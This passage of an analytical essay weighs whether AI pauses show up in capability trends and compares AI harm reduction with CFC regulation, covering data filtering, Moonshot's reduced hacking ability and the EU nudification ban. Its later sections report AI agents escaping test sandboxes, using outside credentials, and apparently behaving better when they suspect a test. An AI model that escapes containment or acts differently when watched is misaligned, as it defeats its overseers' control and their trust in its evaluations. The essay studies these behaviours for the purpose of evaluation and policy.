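share of trend = 2^(−d/T)

If the time horizon doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves it 21% below trend. At the latest pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, the same delay leaves it 23% below.

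| Length of delay | Shortfall if horizons double every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| 6 weeks | 13% | 21% | 23% |
| 90 days | 25% | 40% | 43% |

The bottom of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 58% below the central estimate, so a shortfall of 23% would fall within the margin of error. Averaging over many models would help, but if each measurement strays from the trend as widely as that margin implies, we would need about 50 models before the pause and 50 after it to find a 23% drop with reasonable confidence, even if we knew the slope exactly. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data covered 26 AI systems in all. The true scatter may be smaller, since METR gives many of the same tasks to every model and some errors cancel. With half the scatter, 12 models on each side would be enough, but at the current pace the trend might well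 change before companies had released them.

The chart also tracks the best model from any company, so a pause at one company affects it only until a rival overtakes that company. If the leader is two months ahead and pauses for six weeks, the best model arrives six weeks late. If the leader is only two weeks ahead, a rival takes the lead after two weeks, and the line falls only about 8% below trend.

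Another weakness of public trend lines is that they plot only released models. GPT-6.1 Astra existed by September 28, when OpenAI decided not to release it. Holding back a finished model lowers the public line even though the company's capability has not changed. A pause in training shows up only months later, when the delayed model would have come out, so a delay that began in November 2026 would not yet appear on any public chart.

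Release dates also moved for other reasons in 2026. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials were concerned about its capabilities. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a compute shortage so severe that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September. If the autumn's models are slightly below trend, a chip shortage will be as good an explanation as a pause.

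So a straight line through 2026 would tell us almost nothing about whether these pauses worked. Nor would a small dip.

### When later growth reverses a pause

The calculation so far assumes that a six-week pause delays capability by six weeks. The delay may be much shorter because of catch-up growth (often called an overhang), in which progress speeds up after a pause because chips and ideas accumulated during it. Suppose a company postpones a training run for six weeks while its new data centres keep opening and its researchers keep testing ideas on small models. When it starts the run, it has all the chips and methods it would have had by then anyway, so it can train a better model than the one it had planned. On a graph, the capability trend would have a gap and then continue where it would have been without the pause.

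Lifland estimates that this is roughly what will happen at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's model implies that the six-week delay in pretraining, while research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
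| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The waits in the table have a larger effect because they slow the research itself, and do so again with every new model. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would leave capability 49 to 62% below trend, a gap that might be large enough to see. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

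Even the effect of a halt to all research would partly fade, because the compute for experiments keeps growing. Suppose the total compute a company has ever used for experiments grows fivefold a year. Six weeks without experiments would leave that total 17% lower than it would have been. A year later, the shortfall would be only 3%.

AI development can fully catch up after a pause only if companies keep buying chips at the old rate during it. They probably would during a six-week pause, because they order data centres far in advance, but they might not during one that lasted several years. Training compute has grown fivefold a year while its cost has grown 3.5-fold, so the computation each dollar buys has grown only about 1.4-fold. If investors lost patience and spending stayed flat for a year, cheaper computation would supply less than a quarter of the usual growth, measured on a logarithmic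 scale. Each month of a long pause may therefore have a more lasting effect than each month of a short one.

A sudden jump in capability after a pause also requires that companies be free to use everything they have stored up. A law could prevent this by lifting the limit in steps, so that the first training run after the pause is no larger than the next run would be on a gradual path. One safety reason to do so is that a sudden jump to a much stronger model gives people no chance to study the models in between.

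The pause must also add no permanent overhead, but OpenAI's did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. If OpenAI monitored all its work, it would need 1.2 times as many chips to do the same research. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would put the company about six weeks behind for as long as the monitoring continued. The actual lag is shorter because OpenAI monitors only part of its work, but a modest permanent safeguard can set a company back as far as a pause that attracts far more attention.

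There is little historical evidence for full catch-up. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for other technologies that had caught up quickly to their old trend after a pause, and found no clear example. The costs that Farmer and Lafond studied also showed no tendency to return to their old trend after a bad year. American nuclear power has not made up the growth it lost after 1973. Among the cases of restraint, the closest to a counterexample is the burst of geoengineering papers after the taboo weakened, but papers are much easier to produce than reactors or AI models.

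This record is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because when people stop building something, they usually stop buying the parts too. The suppliers of American reactors, for example, had little reason to keep making components that nobody ordered. But companies want AI chips for serving customers as well as for training, so the stock would keep growing through a short pause. Heninger's result is a good reason to doubt that catch-up is automatic, but for a six-week delay with research still running, Lifland's figure of two or three days seems closer to the truth than six weeks.

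### The prisoner's dilemma between companies

"Pacing the Frontier" says that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. Suppose two companies get a payoff of 3 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing whether the other slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1), so both race and each gets 2.

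A company might refuse to stop even if it isn't greedy. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly itself and a 60% chance if a rival does. That company would believe that stopping alone lowers humanity's chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. But every company can think it is the careful one, and they cannot all be right.

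The events of 2026 count against the strictest version of the argument. OpenAI stopped some of its work twice, reporting "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic gave up six weeks of pretraining without waiting for anyone else. But both companies lost only weeks, and OpenAI acted after accidents that had embarrassed it. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so pausing alone for a year would be far more expensive.

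Some of the proposed answers change the payoffs. If racing alone is dangerous enough to the company that does it, its payoff of 4 in the example might fall to 2.5. Each company would then do better to slow down if its rivals did, and would need only to be confident that they were slowing. Lawsuits lower the payoff from racing. In November, EconoTimes reported that California was suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. A law that applied to every American company would do more, because it would lower the payoff even for a company that saw no danger in racing.

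Outside evaluators address the problem of trust. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic has begun to admit them without waiting for its rivals. They can also find problems that a company has missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. But evaluators only report that a company has broken a promise, and if the companies face a true prisoner's dilemma, someone also has to punish the one that broke it.

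Companies can't easily arrange a slowdown among themselves. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. Anthropic therefore asks for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism", and Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

Amodei has also long relied on what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says other companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. The tactic works best for the leading company, so it also gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front, which encourages others to race for capability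 as well.

None of this binds China. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. That works for a delay of weeks or a few months. But he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so a slowdown of several years would use up the lead unless China slowed too. China might slow somewhat without an agreement if its developers depend on copying American models, but nobody should plan on that. On this point, Lifland's case for a treaty is stronger than Amodei's case for managing without one, if Lifland is right about how many years the safety research will take.

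### What would show that pacing worked

Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, asked how anyone could know that Anthropic's delay was real. The company might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. To find out, someone outside the company would have to see the schedule from before the decision and check how the chips were used during the six weeks. Evaluators with an employee's access could do both. Another reader thought that someone inside would probably speak out if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. That is some reassurance, but it depends on one person having the courage to do so.

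Internal measurements, such as the Anthropic scores that METR has analysed, would be much better than public ones. If evaluators recorded when each model finished training, including models the company never released, release decisions would no longer distort the trend. They could also test partly trained models every week, giving them far more than a dozen data points on each side of a pause.

A comparison group will be harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the same months, so neither shows what the other would have done without a slowdown. Google and the Chinese companies are possible comparisons, but a pause by the leaders could slow them too, since they all learn from the leaders' work. A legally required waiting period might provide a better comparison if it applied only above a capability threshold. Evaluators could then compare models just above and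 just below the threshold, as economists did with counties and the particulate ceiling, although companies might deliberately keep a model just under the threshold.

Whatever the method, someone would have to repeat the measurement six months or a year later. If a six-week shortfall at the end of a pause shrank to three days by the following summer, that would be evidence of catch-up growth, and it would support longer waits or permanent costs over further one-off delays. Forecasts published beforehand would make the test fairer. Lifland has already published one, so if Congress passes a 60-to-90-day wait and internal records later show no delay to AI research, the AI Futures Project's model will have been wrong.

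Amodei also wants companies to use the extra time from pacing wisely, as well as to delay. OpenAI said how it used its two weeks in August, and a fair test is whether its agents now escape less often relative to their capabilities. Anthropic chose to delay for six weeks to improve security and alignment. If its next model starts training in January with the same protection for its weights and no better evidence of its alignment, the delay will have failed by the company's own standard, even if it measurably slowed AI down.

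## Refrigerants and AI models: reducing harm while progress continues

Even if every attempt to slow AI fails and models keep improving at today's pace, that does not settle what AI does to people. The outcome claim needs a further assumption, that harm rises along with capability. We can write the total as

total harm = amount of use × harm per use

Even if nobody can control how much people use a technology, total harm will fall if harm per use falls faster than use grows. This happened with refrigeration after 1987, and some AI developers have begun trying something similar.

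### More cooling, almost no CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and for cleaning electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. At the time, scientists had not confirmed that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. As the evidence improved, governments turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones.

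According to the UN Environment Programme, world consumption of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 110,000 in 2001. It fell to almost nothing after 2010. The International Energy Agency found that the energy people used to cool buildings more than tripled between 1990 and 2016. A forecaster in 1987 could have correctly predicted that cooling would keep spreading and still been wrong to infer that the ozone layer must keep thinning. Scientists now expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

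The UN Environment Programme estimated that without the treaty, the world would have used 3 million tonnes of CFCs in 2010. That implies growth of about 4% a year, which is plausible because energy use for cooling grew about that fast, but the estimate is still an extrapolation. The treaty's separate deadlines for rich and developing countries give better evidence. Rich countries had almost stopped using CFCs by 1996, while use in developing countries rose into the mid-1990s and fell as their own limits approached. Cheaper substitutes would have helped developing countries anyway, but they don't easily explain why each group's decline matched its own deadline.

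An earlier, narrower rule had no lasting effect on total CFC output. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and world output of the two main CFCs fell for a few years. Other uses then grew, and by 1987 output was back to about its 1974 peak.

### What could replace CFCs in 1987

Determinists can object that CFCs were easy to give up because other chemicals did the same job. That was true for some uses when governments signed the treaty. Spray cans could use cheap hydrocarbons, and many air conditioners already used HCFC-22, a related gas that does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone.

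HFC-134a was a promising molecule for refrigerators and car air conditioners, but nobody was making it on a commercial scale, its long-term toxicity was unknown, and it did not mix with the oils that existing compressors used. The chemical company DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Companies began selling HFC-134a at the end of 1990, and by the mid-1990s nearly all new cars with air conditioning used it.

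Electronics firms had expected particular trouble because they depended on a CFC to clean circuit boards. In January 1988, four months after the signing, the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent made from citrus peel could do much of that cleaning.

The substitutes were nearly ready in 1987, but the prospect of a ban made them worth finishing. This makes the Montreal Protocol an easier case than AI, though not as easy as it looks now that the substitutes are familiar.

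### Replacement gases that warm the climate

HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in cars, does not destroy ozone, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas. Over a century, a kilogram of it warms the climate about 1,430 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, compared with about 10,900 times for CFC-12. The switch therefore cut the warming per kilogram by a factor of 7.6. If use then grows 10% a year, it rises 7.6-fold in about 21 years, which cancels the annual climate benefit.

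In October 2016 governments therefore agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut the use of such gases by more than 80% over about three decades. Part of this problem was avoidable. From 1993, European manufacturers sold refrigerators that ran on isobutane, a hydrocarbon that does not harm ozone and has little effect on the climate. Its use spread more slowly elsewhere because it is flammable. Some of the newest car refrigerants also have a drawback, since they break down into a chemical that persists in water.

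The Montreal Protocol still slowed global warming overall, because CFCs would have caused more warming than their replacements did. But the protocol was aimed at protecting the ozone layer, so it gave companies no reason to avoid replacements that warmed the climate, and governments took 29 years to correct that.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of training data

AI developers can choose what a model learns, though they can't swap one ingredient for another. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving text about dangerous biology out of the training data would keep a model from learning about it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the full data for one model and filtered versions for the others.

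To build the filter, the researchers used an AI model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones, and dropped only 5%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

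The researchers tested the result with harmless questions on topics related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder version, where the model never saw the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not fall.

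Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so the researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that a developer adds after the main training. Even ordinary training on Wikipedia text quickly weakened one of the best existing safeguards, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

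This is much better evidence than a trend line, because the models had the same design and amount of training and differed only in their training data. They would appear at almost the same point on a chart of general capability.

However, the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, so a well-funded group could go much further. Filtering also failed when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the question, because the models could read it like any other text. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage at once. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

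Today's models are far larger than the ones in this experiment, but the evidence on size is encouraging so far. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. The largest models in those studies were still small, at 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters, and a model that can reason well might work out some of the information that was filtered out.

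Filtering also has drawbacks. A model trained on nothing about dangerous viruses is less useful to someone developing a vaccine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, but lists high costs, errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties. Harmful fragments also appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing only the fragments.

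### Why Moonshot's cut did less

Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier. During training, the model got steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in two later stages of training, one of them reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both stages before the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

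Moonshot measured the effect by giving the model the code of real programs with recently disclosed flaws, plus a short hint, and asking it to take control of them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81% and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. On a general coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

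Moonshot reduced one dangerous ability in a model that was improving at almost everything else, but the reduction cancelled only about a sixth of the gain since K3. The reduction matters even less to an attacker who can choose between targets. If success on one flaw is independent of success on another, the chance of exploiting at least one of two flaws falls only from 99% to 96%.

Hacking may be harder to filter than biology. Much of what *Deep Ignorance* removed was specialised knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, whereas a model that writes and debugs code well already has most of what it needs to attack code. Moonshot also began filtering late, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which had already finished its main training. *DETER* (2026), a study of another way to suppress abilities during training, cites evidence that filtering works less well when developers start it later.

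Outsiders can check only half of the comparison, because they can test the released model but not the version that scored 90.5%. Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing a result that makes its safeguard's effect look modest.

### A stronger model that broke fewer rules

Developers can also change what a model does with the abilities it has. Anthropic tests its models in a sandbox, a closed environment they are not supposed to leave, and deliberately weakens the sandbox to see whether they will. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

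Capability rose in the same period. In one test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two models left the sandbox at almost the same rate, 3.1% and 3.3%. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check.

The 3.1% is open to serious doubt, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

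We can work out how much suspicion it would take to explain the whole fall. Let s be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, and assume that it never breaks the rules in those. Its rate when it suspects nothing is then

3.1% / (1 − s)

With s at 43%, the unsuspecting rate is 5.4%, still far below 39%. The model would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios for the unsuspecting rate to have stayed at 39%. That is much more often than in the audits, but we can't exclude it, because a deliberately weakened sandbox may look more like a test than an ordinary task does. Most of the improvement is probably real, though the evidence is weaker than it appears from the two percentages alone.

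The figures also do not show what caused the fall, because they compare successive models rather than one model trained in two ways. They are rates, so if companies gave such agents 13 times as much work, the total number of violations would return to its earlier level. Growing use of HFC-134a eroded its climate benefit in the same way.

Anthropic also controls who gets which abilities. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which passes the riskiest cybersecurity requests and most biology research requests to a weaker model instead of answering them. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. The difference in what a member of the public can do with the two products therefore comes entirely from Anthropic's decision.

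### The European ban on nudification apps

Governments can target an outcome directly. On December 2, 2026, the European Union began banning AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, along with systems that make child sexual abuse material. The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban covers both selling and using these systems. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

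Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that general-purpose systems may stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as a way to detect abuse. The law does not try to stop image generators from improving.

A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is a poor start, but regulators have had no time to investigate anyone, so it is too early to call the ban a failure. The number of websites is also a crude measure, because closing one site with most of the users would help more than closing nine that few people visit.

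| Measure | Sign that the ban works | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Popular sites available in the EU | Fewer, and they stay closed | Owners reopen under new names |
| Visits from the EU and from similar countries without a ban | EU visits fall further | Users can disguise their location |
| Test requests to general image generators, using photographs of consenting adults | More refusals | Covers only the tools that researchers try |
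| Complaints to the police | Fewer after a year or two | May rise at first as victims learn of the law |
| Surveys of pupils and other likely victims | Fewer new cases | Many victims never learn that a fake exists |

Visits are the most practical measure, with similar countries outside the EU as the comparison group. The comparison would understate the ban's effect if some sites shut down everywhere because of European fines. National authorities won't all begin enforcing the ban at once, which allows a second test, as the staggered timing of the American workers' compensation laws did.

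Surveys measure the harm most directly, but they need a baseline from before the ban. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, cites research that found sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women. Researchers could repeat that search every year with the same method, counting only new images, to see whether fewer people were making them. However, politicians are not typical victims, and schools would need a separate study.

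### If someone else builds the unsafe version

Determinists have a good reply to all of these cases. A careful company can filter its data and a government can ban an app, but somebody else will offer the unsafe version, and people who want to do harm will use it.

Whether this is right depends on the kind of harm. Many harms add up across everyone who uses a product. Suppose one company's agents do 30% of all AI agent work, and the company cuts their violation rate from 39% to 3.1% while its rivals stay at 39%. The overall rate falls to about 28%. The improvement is smaller than it would be if the rivals also acted, but it remains unless customers leave the careful company because they prefer agents that break rules. Few employers would, although some might if the careful agents were slower.

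The objection is much stronger for harms that need only one capable attacker, because that attacker will choose the best model available. Moonshot lowered its own model's score by 9.5 points, but DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. The best score among these open models was therefore only 4.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Once another developer publishes a model that scores above 90%, that reduction will disappear.

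Open weights and easy copying make the objection stronger. People can remove the safeguards from a published model, and nobody can recall it. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards, without being removed, failed to stop it from attempting attacks when the British and American governments tested it. The same problem applies to nudification, because a person with a decent computer can run an open image model at home, out of reach of any European regulator.

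A ban can still help when most people who cause a harm are not very determined. A teenager who would upload a classmate's photograph to a website on impulse may not install and configure a model to do the same thing. The ban could prevent many such cases even if it stopped no one with technical skill. It would help far less with biological weapons, where the main worry is a few skilled people.

The objection also applied to CFCs, which are cheap and easy to make. A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have built factories and sold to everyone else. The negotiators anticipated this, so from 1990 members had to refuse CFCs from countries that had not joined. Rich countries also set up a fund to help developing countries switch, which has since approved more than $4 billion. Eventually every country joined.

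Some people cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. The cheating amounted to about 1% of the world's former consumption, and it did little damage because ozone loss depends on the total amount of gas. A treaty against a harm that one attacker could cause would have to prevent cheating much more reliably.

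For now, the objection applies somewhat less to AI companies, because few developers can afford to train a frontier model and those that publish their weights are usually some months behind. In the government tests, Kimi K3 gained full control in none of 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, while the best American models succeeded in about 20. Another developer will probably publish a model that can do this, but not immediately.

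Defenders can use the interval to fix bugs. Pogorelec quotes a statement praising Mythos 5.2 in which the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mozilla had worked with Anthropic all year to harden the Firefox browser with successive Claude models, and that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. An attacker who gets an equally strong model six months later will face a browser with fewer bugs to exploit. That helps only people who have installed the updates, and many old systems never receive any.
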